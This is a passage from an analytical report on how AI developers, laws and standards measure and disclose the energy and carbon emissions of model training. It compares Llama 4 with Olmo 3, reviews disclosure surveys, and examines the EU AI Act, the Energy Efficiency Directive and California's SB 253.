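Multiplying Scout's hours by 700 watts gives 3,500 MWh, the figure that *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) lists for the model. Dividing Scout's reported emissions by that energy gives 0.387 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, and Maverick's numbers give the same value. Meta describes the 700 watts as peak power "adjusted for power usage efficiency", but 700 watts is the H100's rating, with nothing added for cooling. The model card doesn't show whether Meta applied a PUE at a later step. If it did, the actual carbon intensity was below 0.387 (0.352 at a PUE of 1.1); otherwise, the reported emissions leave out cooling.

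The entry also leaves out the rest of the servers, hardware manufacture and development. It has no row for Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model that Meta was pretraining on 32,000 GPUs when it announced the family. Ten days of that run would use more GPU-hours than training Scout and Maverick combined. Meta adds, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, that nobody else will incur these training emissions because the models are openly available. Open availability is a reason to divide the emissions among many users, but it doesn't reduce the total.

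Hugging Face's own template for carbon data has five fields, reproduced in *The Hidden AI Race* (Agarwal and Chakraborti, 2025): emissions in grams, the source of the number, the type of training, the location and the hardware. It has no field for GPU-hours, energy, average power or PUE, so readers may be unable to check the emissions figure even when a developer fills in every field. Many developers do not complete the template. To build a usable dataset, Agarwal and Chakraborti had to remove unit labels, convert kilograms to grams and use a language model to find emissions figures in the model cards' free text.

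### Trackers, calculators and life-cycle studies

CodeCarbon, Carbontracker and experiment-impact-tracker are programs that run alongside a training job. They read the power sensors of the GPUs and host processors at short intervals, add up the energy and multiply it by a carbon intensity. Carbontracker can also predict a run's total from its early stages.

The sensors do not measure fans, storage or the network. Cooling is included, if at all, as an assumed multiplier, and hardware manufacture is left out. *From Cradle to Cloud* recommends direct measurement over estimates from GPU-hours, but warns that the results depend on which hardware the software detects and what it assumes about overhead and carbon intensity. The paper therefore asks developers to publish those assumptions and, where possible, the raw readings.

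An energy tracker can't measure a run if it wasn't switched on at the time, as with Moshi's past runs. Trackers suit development work because they can log each small run automatically. *From Cradle to Cloud* cites a dataset with measured energy for more than 60,000 deep-learning experiments, so logging on that scale is possible, but few studies add up the energy of all the runs used to develop a model.

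Calculators such as ML CO2 Impact need no preparation before training, so they can be used for a run that ended years ago or for somebody else's model. The user enters the hardware, running time and cloud region, and the calculator applies an assumed power draw and a regional emission factor. The resulting estimate doesn't use measured power, and it may assume a PUE of 1.0 without disclosing this, which leaves out cooling. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can instead take emissions data from the provider's dashboard.

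Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle study with one of the widest boundaries of any developer's. The company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the study. The study uses location-based emissions, counts electricity for host processors and cooling as well as GPUs, and includes hardware manufacture, water use and mineral depletion.

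Mistral AI's published results for Mistral Large 2 are mostly totals. The figure of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e combines training with use, and the company gives no energy figure, PUE or carbon intensity. It does give 1.14 grams of CO2e for a 400-token response from its assistant. A billion such responses would emit 1,140 tonnes, so a reader could roughly separate training from use if Mistral AI published the number of responses. The company proposes that developers track inference's share of the total internally and choose whether to disclose it. The period covered is also unclear, because the total is for January 2025, "after 18 months of usage", but Mistral AI released Large 2 in July 2024, about six months earlier.

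### What the published figures cover

The table compares four developers' disclosures. "No value" means that the developer's total comes without a separate number for that quantity.

| Model and figure | Activity covered | Power basis | PUE | Emission factor (kg CO2e per kWh) | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, 1,999 t | Training of two released models | Rated maximum of the chip | Mentioned, no value | 0.387 (implied), location-based | Excluded |
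| Gemma, 1,248 t | Pretraining, one total for the family | No value | No value | No value | No value |
| Mistral Large 2, 20,400 t | Training and use | No value | Cooling counted, no value | Location-based, no value | At most 14.5% |
| Olmo 3, 4,251 t | All work before release | Mostly measured at the chip, × 1.74 | 1.2 | 0.332, from the power supplier | 4% |

The figure for Gemma, Google's family of open models, comes from Luccioni and colleagues. Morrison and colleagues criticise Google for reporting a single aggregate figure for Gemma, with no breakdown by model or stage.

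The Olmo 3 entry is the fullest, but it still contains assumptions. To estimate the 675 tonnes from data generation, Morrison and colleagues assumed 200 watts for each half of an AMD chip. The published total matches only if they also applied the PUE and carbon intensity of their Texas cluster to these chips, which are in the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee. Using the Texas carbon intensity makes almost no difference, because Tennessee's grid average is also about 0.33. Readers can check this only because the paper lists its inputs.

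OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have disclosed much less about their commercial models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training electricity, and Raza and colleagues list outside estimates of the model's emissions that range from 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes. Luccioni and colleagues checked the 20 models most used in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came with direct environmental data. Two models from DeepSeek and one from Mistral came with enough technical detail for an outside estimate. None of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI had either. These companies have released their newest models since then, but Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* suggests that little has improved. It found no power data for many of the newest models, though it does not break that finding down by company.

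### How common and consistent reporting is

Luccioni and colleagues classified 754 notable models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025, using Epoch AI's database. They counted a disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy or emissions, and as indirect if the developer published training compute or released the model's weights. No developer made a direct disclosure before 2019. The share of models with direct disclosures rose to 10 per cent in 2022 and then dropped sharply, as companies released more commercial models with few technical details. By early 2025, most new models again had neither kind of disclosure.

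These results somewhat overstate disclosure about training, because anyone with a model's weights can measure how much energy it uses to answer requests but cannot tell from them how many GPU-hours it took to train. Disclosure was less common when models were weighted by use. In May 2025, models with no disclosure handled 84 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, those with indirect disclosure 14 per cent, and those with direct disclosure 2 per cent. These figures cover only one platform and exclude people who use ChatGPT or a similar product directly.

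*Hugging Carbon* looked at open models, where disclosure should be easiest. Of 2,099,013 repositories on Hugging Face, 2,422 had the structured emissions field and 126 mentioned energy or emissions in their descriptions, which together is about 0.12 per cent. Many repositories hold only copies or compressed versions of other models, so this rate exaggerates the problem. A fairer test is the study's set of 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each, after removal of duplicates:

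| Information published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type | 955 | 18.3% |
| Number of chips | 414 | 7.9% |
| Training emissions | 292 | 5.6% |
| Running time | 179 | 3.4% |
| Training region | 54 | 1.0% |
| Electricity use | 15 | 0.3% |
| Carbon intensity | 5 | 0.1% |

Nearly 20 times as many models have an emissions figure as have an electricity figure. For most models with an emissions figure, readers therefore can't tell whether low emissions reflect an efficient training run or a clean grid.

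*Hugging Carbon* started with 338 models with direct disclosures and rejected 46 of them, or 14 per cent, for faults such as wrong units and implausible values, which left 292. The disclosed footprint of one NVIDIA model with 7 billion parameters was 5,380 tonnes, almost ten times GPT-3's, although the model used about a hundredth of GPT-3's computation. At the other extreme, the figure for a text-moderation model was 0.04 grams, equivalent to about one second of GPU work.

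The research literature is uneven as well. For *From Cradle to Cloud*, researchers searched four academic databases in autumn 2025, retrieved 82 records, screened them and followed up citations to reach 61 works from 2019 to 2025. They then assigned each work to every life-cycle stage that it analysed in substance:

- use: 36 works
- training: 31
- data-centre infrastructure: 25
- hardware manufacture: 20
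- experiments: 8
- disposal of hardware: 8
- data preparation: 5
- post-training: none

The assignments required judgement, especially where a paper used "training" to mean several stages. The 25 works on infrastructure are less thorough than they sound, because most apply only a general overhead such as PUE and do not estimate emissions from construction. The zero for post-training is out of date, because Morrison and colleagues have since published Olmo 3's post-training energy stage by stage.

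Even papers that cover the same stage can be hard to compare. In some, it is unclear whether "GPU hours" means hours of one chip or of a whole cluster, which could change the result a thousandfold. Papers commonly assume a PUE of 1.5 to 1.8, although some data centres have a PUE of about 1.1. Assuming 1.8 instead of 1.1 raises the energy estimate by 64 per cent. All 61 works deal with environmental impact, so papers that just introduce a new model probably report even less.

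### Why GPT-3 has two figures

*Hugging Carbon* and Raza and colleagues give 552 tonnes for GPT-3, while Bashir and colleagues give 502. Both figures follow from the published calculation by Patterson and colleagues:

- 1,170 MWh at the servers × 0.429 kg per kWh ≈ 502 tonnes
- 1,287 MWh for the data centre × 0.429 kg per kWh ≈ 552 tonnes

The only difference is the PUE of 1.10. Bashir and colleagues do not mention PUE beside their figure, but the match is so close that the lower figure almost certainly excludes cooling and power distribution.

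"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" compares GPT-3's 502 tonnes of training emissions with BLOOM's 25 and attributes most of the gap to the grids, whose carbon intensities differ by a factor of 7.5. After adjusting for that factor, GPT-3 still appears to have used 2.7 times as much energy. But GPT-3's figure covers all the power its servers drew, whereas BLOOM's covers only dynamic consumption, which was 54.5 per cent of its system's total. Counting the whole system raises BLOOM's emissions to about 45 tonnes. GPT-3's figure with data-centre overhead included is 552 tonnes, so after the same grid adjustment the energy gap shrinks to a factor of 1.6.

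Bashir and colleagues also give a figure of 39.3 tonnes for BLOOM, which they describe as including idle and infrastructure power. That figure is too low to include both, because the 14.6 tonnes they add to the dynamic emissions match the idle share alone. Shared infrastructure would add about 6 tonnes more.

Confusing a model with its family can cause larger discrepancies. Raza and colleagues list 539 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, while *Hugging Carbon* lists 291. The higher figure appears to be Meta's total for all the Llama 2 models. Similarly, "Llama 3" can refer to the two original models, which total 2,290 tonnes, or to the later 3.1 family, which totals 11,390. Luccioni and colleagues call the 3.1 family simply the Llama 3 family.

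### Comparing Llama 4 with Olmo 3

Llama 4's emissions are higher than Olmo 3's when both are calculated on the same basis, although Olmo 3's published total is more than twice Llama 4's.

| Step | Llama 4 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published total, location-based for Llama 4 | 1,999 t | 4,251 t |
| 2. Final runs only | 1,999 t | 647 t |
| 3. Energy behind those figures | 5,166 MWh (chips at rated power) | 1,947 MWh (whole data centre) |
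| 4. Energy for the whole data centre | about 10,000 MWh | 1,947 MWh |
| 5. Emissions at 0.332 kg per kWh | about 3,320 t | 647 t |

Step 2 removes Olmo 3's development, data generation and hardware manufacture because Meta's figure excludes them. Step 3 goes back to energy. Step 4 replaces Llama 4's 700 watts per chip with the 649 watts measured while pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, then multiplies by Olmo 3's combined overhead factor of 2.088. Step 5 applies the same carbon intensity to both, so the result does not depend on the grid.

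Llama 4's final runs therefore used about five times as much energy as Olmo 3's, which is consistent with Meta using 5.0 times as many GPU-hours, apparently on the same type of chip. Comparing actual emissions requires each project's own carbon intensity. At the implied 0.387 kg per kilowatt-hour, Llama 4's emissions come to about 3,870 tonnes, six times Olmo 3's 647. If that factor already includes an unstated PUE of 1.1, Llama 4's total is about 3,520 tonnes.

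Olmo 3's 647 tonnes include post-training, but it is unclear whether Llama 4's GPU-hours do, so the two final-run figures may not cover the same stages. Morrison and colleagues report each stage separately, with 573 tonnes for Olmo 3's pretraining alone. Using that figure instead would raise the energy ratio from 5.1 to at most 5.8.

The comparison cannot be extended beyond the final runs because data are missing. Meta does not report an R&D multiplier for Llama 4 or the energy used for Behemoth or synthetic data. Applying a borrowed multiplier of 3 to 10 would put Llama 4's development and final runs at roughly 10,000 to 33,000 tonnes, compared with 3,404 for Olmo 3, but the width of that range comes entirely from the multiplier. A market-based comparison is also impossible because Olmo 3 has no market-based figure to compare with Meta's figure of zero.

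These figures also don't show which developer trained more efficiently. Meta used a data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4. If Scout, which activates 17 billion parameters per token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 2.9 times as much computation as the larger Olmo 3 model's. Scout used 4.8 times as many GPU-hours. The difference could reflect lower utilisation, training on more than 30 trillion tokens, or hours spent on other stages. Meta reports a single total for each model, which does not distinguish between these explanations.

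### Proposed remedies

Bashir and colleagues recommend reporting energy separately from carbon, so that readers can tell whether low emissions come from an efficient run or a clean grid. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to report figures for each stage, including post-training and data generation, and at minimum to state how large development was relative to the final run. That ratio is ambiguous without a definition and a unit. Olmo 3's development emissions were 4.3 times those of its final runs, while its R&D multiplier, which also counts the final runs, is 5.3 in emissions and 5.6 in GPU-hours.

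For the training run, *From Cradle to Cloud* proposes reporting GPU-hours, average power, carbon intensity, PUE, and whether the figure covers the chips or the whole facility. Raza and colleagues would add the estimation method and the base model the developer started from. The comparison above would have needed far fewer assumptions if those items had been available for Llama 4.

Bashir and colleagues divide their proposal into tiers according to what prevents a developer from reporting more. The first tier requires only a decision to publish, the second requires data that few organisations collect, and the third requires agreement on methods across the industry.

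| | Reportable now | Needs data | Needs consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Final training run | Research, development and data processing | How to divide a base model's training among its users |
| Power | Whole system, final run | Whole system, all activity | How to divide a shared cluster's power |
| Hardware | Estimates from public data | Manufacturers' and operators' own data | A standard method of calculation |
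| Carbon intensity | Annual average, location-based | Hourly values | Average or marginal, location-based or market-based |

Under this scheme, the Llama 4 card reaches the first level, "reportable now", for activity and carbon intensity, but falls short on power and hardware. Olmo 3 reaches the second level for activity and the first for hardware and carbon intensity. It arguably misses the first level on power, because its whole-system figure is estimated from chip readings and a general overhead factor instead of measured with a meter. Developers could fully meet the "reportable now" level with modest effort, but even careful ones currently don't.

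The main weakness is the treatment of development. Someone who followed the first tier for Olmo 3 would publish about 666 tonnes out of 4,251 tonnes, even after including the final runs' share of the hardware. Bashir and colleagues partly address this by requiring developers to document every exclusion and estimate its size, which in effect asks for a rough multiplier from the start. That seems right, because a laboratory with its own cluster usually knows a project's total GPU-hours and can divide them by the final run's hours without any new measurement.

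### Objections to fuller reporting

Companies have commercial reasons to keep training energy and emissions secret. Energy shows competitors roughly how much computation a company bought, and dividing emissions by energy gives the carbon intensity, which narrows down where the data centre is. *From Cradle to Cloud* notes that some papers use the US average carbon intensity to avoid revealing locations. A developer who does this can still publish the energy, but the scale of the run is harder to conceal, since anyone who knows the type of chip can convert energy into approximate GPU-hours. Commercial secrecy is therefore some reason not to publish exact energy on the day of release, but a much weaker reason to withhold an R&D multiplier or a PUE, neither of which reveals a model's design or size.

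Small teams have more reason than large companies to object to the effort of reporting. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary reporting can become a requirement in practice if conferences and funders adopt it, and that the work would burden independent researchers most. They would accept coarse estimates and introduce any expectations gradually. Large operators already track their data centres' efficiency to control costs. Morrison and colleagues argue that detailed reporting is practical, citing their own accounts of a complicated project with several model variants, but they had power readings to work from. Reconstructing a project afterwards, as with Moshi, takes more guesswork.

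The hardest objection to answer is that a developer could leave out failed runs without outsiders knowing. Raza and colleagues reply that imperfect reports are better than none and that estimates from hardware and running time make gross underreporting harder. *Hugging Carbon* offers some support, since simple checks of this kind exposed both the NVIDIA figure and the one-second moderation model, and the NVIDIA figure no longer appears on the model's page. But those checks compare a disclosure with the computation that a finished model required, and there is no such benchmark for development. If a laboratory omitted a third of its experiments, its multiplier would still look plausible. An auditor with access to the cluster's job records could catch the omission, and a company's total spending or power capacity would at least set an upper limit.

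Raza and colleagues also concede that disclosure alone will not overcome the commercial pressure to scale up, and they cite research that found voluntary carbon-reporting programmes had little effect on emissions. They want major open-source releases to include standard footprint reports by 2027, without a legal requirement. The record so far gives little reason to expect this. Direct disclosure was voluntary throughout the years that Luccioni and colleagues studied, and it declined as the models were becoming commercially important.

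## Laws and formal standards for reporting

Under voluntary reporting, most commercial models have no published figure for training energy. Lawmakers have begun to require some of the missing data, through the EU's AI Act for models, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive for data centres, and California's SB 253 for whole companies. Only the AI Act requires an energy figure for a single model, and developers give that figure to regulators, not to the public.

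### The EU AI Act

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a model's provider (usually its developer) to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The provider must give this documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty applies to models on the EU market wherever they were trained.

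Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider that does not know the figure may base it on the computing resources used. The Annex gives no unit or method, and it does not specify which activities count toward the model's energy consumption.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

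Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* turns the Annex's phrase into specific entries:

- the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures
- the method used to measure or estimate that energy
- the computation used for training, in FLOP
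- the training time, in calendar days and in "hardware days" for each type of chip
- the computation needed for an inference task that the provider chooses and describes

The Form has no entry for PUE, carbon intensity, hardware manufacture or training location. A regulator with a completed Form would therefore know the energy used but could not convert it to tonnes of emissions without asking for more information.

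#### Whether experiments and failed runs count

Neither the Annex nor the Form's energy entry makes clear whether training energy covers only the final run or the whole project. The entry reads "amount of energy used for training" and does not define training, so a provider could report either figure.

The best evidence for a narrow reading comes from another part of the same rules. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on counting those operations include pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even for samples that the developer later discards. They let providers leave out computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and give exploratory research and failed experiments in generating synthetic data as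 examples. The same exclusion would cover ablations and most tuning runs, as well as an abandoned training run if the developer kept only what people learned from it.

If providers used this boundary for energy, they would omit most of the footprint of a project like Olmo 3. Final runs and data generation account for 1,322 of the project's 4,079 tonnes excluding hardware, or 32 per cent. The guidelines also exclude the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer that published its data could omit that part too. For Olmo 3, this would reduce the reported share to 16 per cent.

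But the European Commission wrote these rules to sort models by capability, and some of them make little sense for estimating electricity use. For example, providers may leave out the operations used to recompute intermediate results to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, so the chips may do, and draw power for, a third more arithmetic than the provider reports.

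The wording of Annex XI also provides an argument for a wider reading. It separately lists the resources used "to train the model", while its energy item covers the consumption "of the model", with no mention of training. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the duty as covering energy used in models "including their development", though this is a summary in a press notice, not a ruling. For now, nothing in the Act or the Code clearly requires a provider to include experiments or failed runs, and a provider can defend reporting only its final run.

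#### Who sees the figure

The Form states which groups are entitled to each entry. The AI Office and national authorities can receive the training energy figure, but companies that build products on the model cannot. The authorities receive it only after a request that states a legal basis and purpose, and they must keep it confidential. A company that wants to add its share of a supplier's training emissions to its own footprint therefore cannot use the Act to obtain that figure.

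Open-source models are partly exempt. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, their providers need not supply the documentation to authorities or other companies unless the model poses systemic risk. Olmo 3's larger model took about 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer, which has published the fullest accounts, probably has no duty to report energy use. Developers of the largest closed models must report it, but the public cannot see what they submit.

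#### The "N/A" option

Providers may enter "N/A" for training energy if they cannot estimate it because a computing or hardware supplier has withheld critical information. They must then state what kind of information they lack. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. He argued that the option contradicts the AI Act's binding text and makes the reporting duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

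The complaint is well founded, because Annex XI already allows an estimate from computing resources when data are missing, and the Form asks for enough information to make one. A provider that reports 200,000 days on H100 chips has disclosed 4.8 million GPU-hours, which is about 6.5 GWh at Olmo 3's power draw and overheads. An estimate that is off by tens of per cent would still be far more useful than a blank. Leaving the entry blank does less harm at the AI Office, which receives the hardware days, than at national authorities, which see only a broad range for training time and the order of magnitude of the computation.

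The Commission told Lagodinsky in reply that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend parts of it. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain that position. She closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome as encouragement, which does not bind the Commission.

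#### A common method

Article 53(5) allows the Commission to set binding methods of measurement and calculation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until it does, providers describe their own methods in the Form. In April 2026 the Commission began consulting developers for a study of these methods, with a deadline of 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The consultation does not change providers' duties. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes the aim as a measurement framework covering development, training and inference, and possibly an energy and emissions label for AI. The mention of development suggests that the Commission is at least considering a boundary wider than the final run.

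### Data centres under the Energy Efficiency Directive

The Energy Efficiency Directive's reporting rules apply to data centres in the EU, regardless of what their computers are used for. Operators must report if their computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (Arthur Cox, 2026). About 400 H100 chips at full power would reach that threshold, counting Olmo 3's allowance for other equipment. Operators send energy data and performance indicators to a European database that the Commission set up under a 2024 regulation.

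Philip Lee, another law firm, says Article 12 of the Directive requires member states to make data centres publish information on their energy performance. In practice, the public sees very little about any one site. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* that the 2024 rules forbid the Commission and national governments to release figures for individual data centres, a restriction technology companies had lobbied for. The Commission therefore publishes only totals, such as 20.7 TWh of electricity for 2025. The data are incomplete, so part of any recorded growth may come from more operators reporting.

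In September 2026, the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports challenged this secrecy by filing a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information that the EU joined in 2005.

The European Commission introduced a rating scheme the same month in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). From summer 2027, labels will grade sites from A to G on energy efficiency, water use and clean power. The March 2026 draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), set a PUE of 1.15 or less for class A and up to 1.25 for class B. Olmo 3's cluster, with a PUE of 1.2, would be in class B under the draft thresholds.

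A label of this kind could replace the assumed PUE in an outside estimate if the estimator knows where the model was trained. It would not help estimate the size of the run, because a small site and one a hundred times larger can have the same PUE. Lighthouse objects to the label for this reason, arguing that using ratios instead of total consumption favours the industry.

Even a site's total would rarely reveal one model's share. A large data centre may train several models, serve users and host unrelated customers in the same year, and a project may run its experiments at other sites. The Directive also doesn't cover data centres outside the EU, where most of the models discussed so far were trained.

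### Company totals under California law

California's SB 253 requires public and private companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) puts the number of companies at about 2,500, including the large AI developers. The first reports, due in November 2026, will be public and cover Scope 1 (direct emissions) and Scope 2 (purchased electricity). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had previously published a carbon report.

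A second set of reports, due in 2027, would have covered Scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and others in a company's value chain. Hours before the November deadline, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the Scope 1 and 2 requirements but found the Scope 3 requirement illegal, according to Marketplace. The state could still appeal to the US Supreme Court.

The loss of Scope 3 matters a great deal for AI because many developers rent their chips. When a cloud company owns and runs the data centre, emissions from the electricity used in a customer's training run normally count under the cloud company's Scope 2 and the customer's Scope 3. A developer that rents all its computing could therefore file an accurate report that contains almost none of its training emissions. Anthropic's new data-centre leases may bring some of its electricity emissions into Scope 2, depending on who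 controls the equipment. Emissions from making chips also fall under Scope 3 for the companies that buy the chips.

For a developer that owns its data centres, the reported total includes training, but outsiders cannot separate training from the rest. Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that technology companies' environmental reports have no line for AI. The total also includes offices, other products and requests from users. It covers one year, whereas a project's experiments and final run may fall in different years. If the company uses a market-based Scope 2 figure, electricity contracts may have reduced that figure to nearly zero.

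The reports can provide an upper limit. If a developer owns all its computing and reports location-based emissions of 100,000 tonnes for a year, its models cannot have caused more operational emissions than that in the year. This limit would help check estimates like the one for Grok 4.

### What the standards define

Laws decide who must report. The method usually comes from standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

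#### Company and product accounting

SB 253 relies on the GHG Protocol, whose corporate standard has companies add up their emissions for each year. Bashir and colleagues point out that the standard does not amortise emissions, so a training run counts in full in the year it takes place, even if the model serves users for another two years. The standard defines the three scopes and requires a company to declare which operations it includes. It does not require a breakdown by model, and the current revision of its Scope 2 rules, which concerns electricity, does not address that gap.

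The GHG Protocol's separate product standard, from 2011, and the carbon-footprint standard ISO 14067 are the relevant documents when a model is treated as a product. Both assign life-cycle emissions to a unit of product. The GHG Protocol standard requires a company to count the processes that make the product, but does not require it to count "non-attributable" processes, such as corporate research and development or capital goods like machinery. Read literally, this would let a developer leave out its experiments and the manufacture of its servers.

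The general standards for life-cycle assessment, ISO 14040 and ISO 14044, instead support including development. ISO 14040 sets out the principles, and ISO 14044 the detailed requirements for defining a boundary, collecting data and dividing shared processes. Under ISO 14044, a study may leave out a process only if its contribution is insignificant. Bashir and colleagues give the usual cut-off as 1 per cent of energy or mass and conclude that development is far too large to exclude. They cite a development share of 50 to 96 per cent. The lower figure rests on the common misreading of the earlier OLMo accounts, but their conclusion still holds, because even the smallest development share on record, Noor's, was about 20 per cent of the energy for experiments and main training combined.

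How to resolve the conflict depends on whether an experiment counts as development of one model or as research that serves many models, since only the second resembles corporate research. The product standard's exclusion suits a factory, where research is usually a small overhead, much better than it suits a model whose development uses four times as much energy as its production. A developer that wanted to report a low footprint could still cite the exclusion.

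#### Software and AI standards

The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, created the Software Carbon Intensity score, which is now the international standard ISO/IEC 21031. The formula is:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

- E is the energy that the software uses.
- I is the carbon intensity of the electricity.
- M is the software's share of hardware manufacturing emissions.
- R is the functional unit, such as a request.

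Unlike the GHG Protocol's product standard, the Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification fixes the formula and requires emissions from hardware manufacture to be counted. Buying carbon offsets does not lower the score. But the score is a rate, so it can fall while total emissions rise. The Foundation's extension, SCI for AI, gives separate scores for the provider's work in building a model and the consumer's use of it, which keeps a low figure for inference from being mistaken for the footprint of the whole system. The result still depends on which development work the provider counts and how many units it divides by.

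Other standards bodies have dealt with AI's environmental impact more generally. ISO/IEC 5338 describes the processes in an AI system's life cycle but, as *From Cradle to Cloud* notes, does not specify which metrics developers should declare at each stage. ISO/IEC TR 20226, on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, is a technical report, so it provides information and sets no requirements. The International Telecommunication Union's L.1410 adapts life-cycle assessment to digital goods, networks and services, so it gives assessors a general procedure but no specific rule for failed training runs. The engineering association IEEE opened a project, P7100, to standardise the measurement of AI's environmental impacts, though opening a project does not in itself create a standard that developers could be audited against.

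MLPerf is a benchmark, not a reporting standard. The consortium MLCommons runs it and sets a model, a dataset and a target quality, and companies compete to reach that target fastest. Since 2024, entrants in the training benchmark have also had the option of measuring energy. Because the task is fixed, the results can show which computing system uses less electricity to train the same model, which footprints of different models cannot show. The results exclude the energy a developer used on its own model and any tuning an entrant did before the measured run.

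#### Product category rules

In established industries, product category rules, which ISO 14025 provides for, close most of these gaps. Each rule covers one type of product and specifies which life-cycle stages a company must count, the functional unit, and how to divide shared processes. Companies publish environmental product declarations under the rule, and buyers can compare the results because every manufacturer has used the same boundary.

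No category rule exists for AI training. Bashir and colleagues consider a full rule premature because experts disagree about its scope and too few projects have been measured to justify a single method. They propose their tiered reporting scheme as a step towards one. Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), however, recommends that developers, data-centre operators and users start work on category rules for AI video.

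The report, funded by the BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify, shows how widely the estimates available to a buyer can vary without rules. It estimates 50 to 100 grams of CO2e for a 5.4-second clip on the US grid and attributes most of that range to the size of training emissions and how they are allocated. An outside estimate for one Coca-Cola advertisement, made from 70,000 generated clips, was 27 tonnes. Carbon Trust obtained 2.6 tonnes by changing the assumptions about electricity per prompt and the length and resolution of the clips.

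Carbon Trust asked all the leading video-model developers for data or methods and got no substantive replies. It suggests that developers hold back partly because rivals may calculate their figures differently. Bashir's team, however, wants more data before fixing a method, so the lack of data and the lack of a shared method prolong each other. Video is a reasonable place to start, because a clip of set length and resolution is a clearer unit than a chatbot request. The hardest part, deciding how much of the training footprint to assign to each clip, would be the same for any model.

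### A 10 GWh final run with 40 GWh of experiments

A hypothetical developer uses 10 GWh for a final training run and 40 GWh for experiments, both measured for the whole data centre, so its R&D multiplier for energy is 5. It sells the model in the EU, has more than $1 billion in revenue and does all the work in one calendar year. At the US average of 0.37 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the final run emits 3,700 tonnes and the whole project emits 18,500 tonnes.

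| Rule | What the developer would report | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | 10,000 MWh on the narrow reading, 50,000 on the wide one | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Energy Efficiency Directive | 50 GWh within the site's annual total, if the site is in the EU | Authorities; the public sees combined totals and, from 2027, a rating |
| SB 253, developer's own data centre | 18,500 t (location-based) within the company total | Public |
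| SB 253, rented computing | Nothing for training in Scopes 1 and 2 | – |
| GHG Protocol product standard | At least the final run's 3,700 t | Developer decides |
| ISO 14044 study | 18,500 t plus hardware manufacture | Developer decides |
| SCI for AI | Emissions per unit, including hardware | Developer decides |
| MLPerf | Energy for the benchmark task only | Public, if the developer enters |

The AI Act row would probably apply even if the developer released the weights openly. At Olmo 3's 1,355 watts per H100 and 41 per cent utilisation, 10 GWh is enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the systemic-risk threshold. But the Commission accepts estimates of training computation within 30 per cent, so the developer's own estimate could fall above or below the threshold.

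The software score varies as much as the energy figure, depending on whether it covers the whole project or only the final run. If the model answers 100 million requests a day for 18 months, emissions from the project's electricity come to 0.34 grams per request, and emissions from the final run's electricity alone come to 0.07 grams. Neither figure includes emissions from hardware or inference.

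SB 253 captures the experiments most reliably, as long as the developer owns its data centre, because a company inventory counts electricity whatever its purpose. But readers could not identify the 18,500 tonnes within the published total. If the developer had run the experiments a year earlier, 14,800 of those tonnes would appear in the previous year's report.

None of the rules in the table requires the developer to publish both the 10 GWh and 50 GWh figures for the same model. The Commission could come closest by using Article 53(5) to require separate figures for the final run and for development. Even then, the public would not see either figure unless the EU also changed the confidentiality rules.
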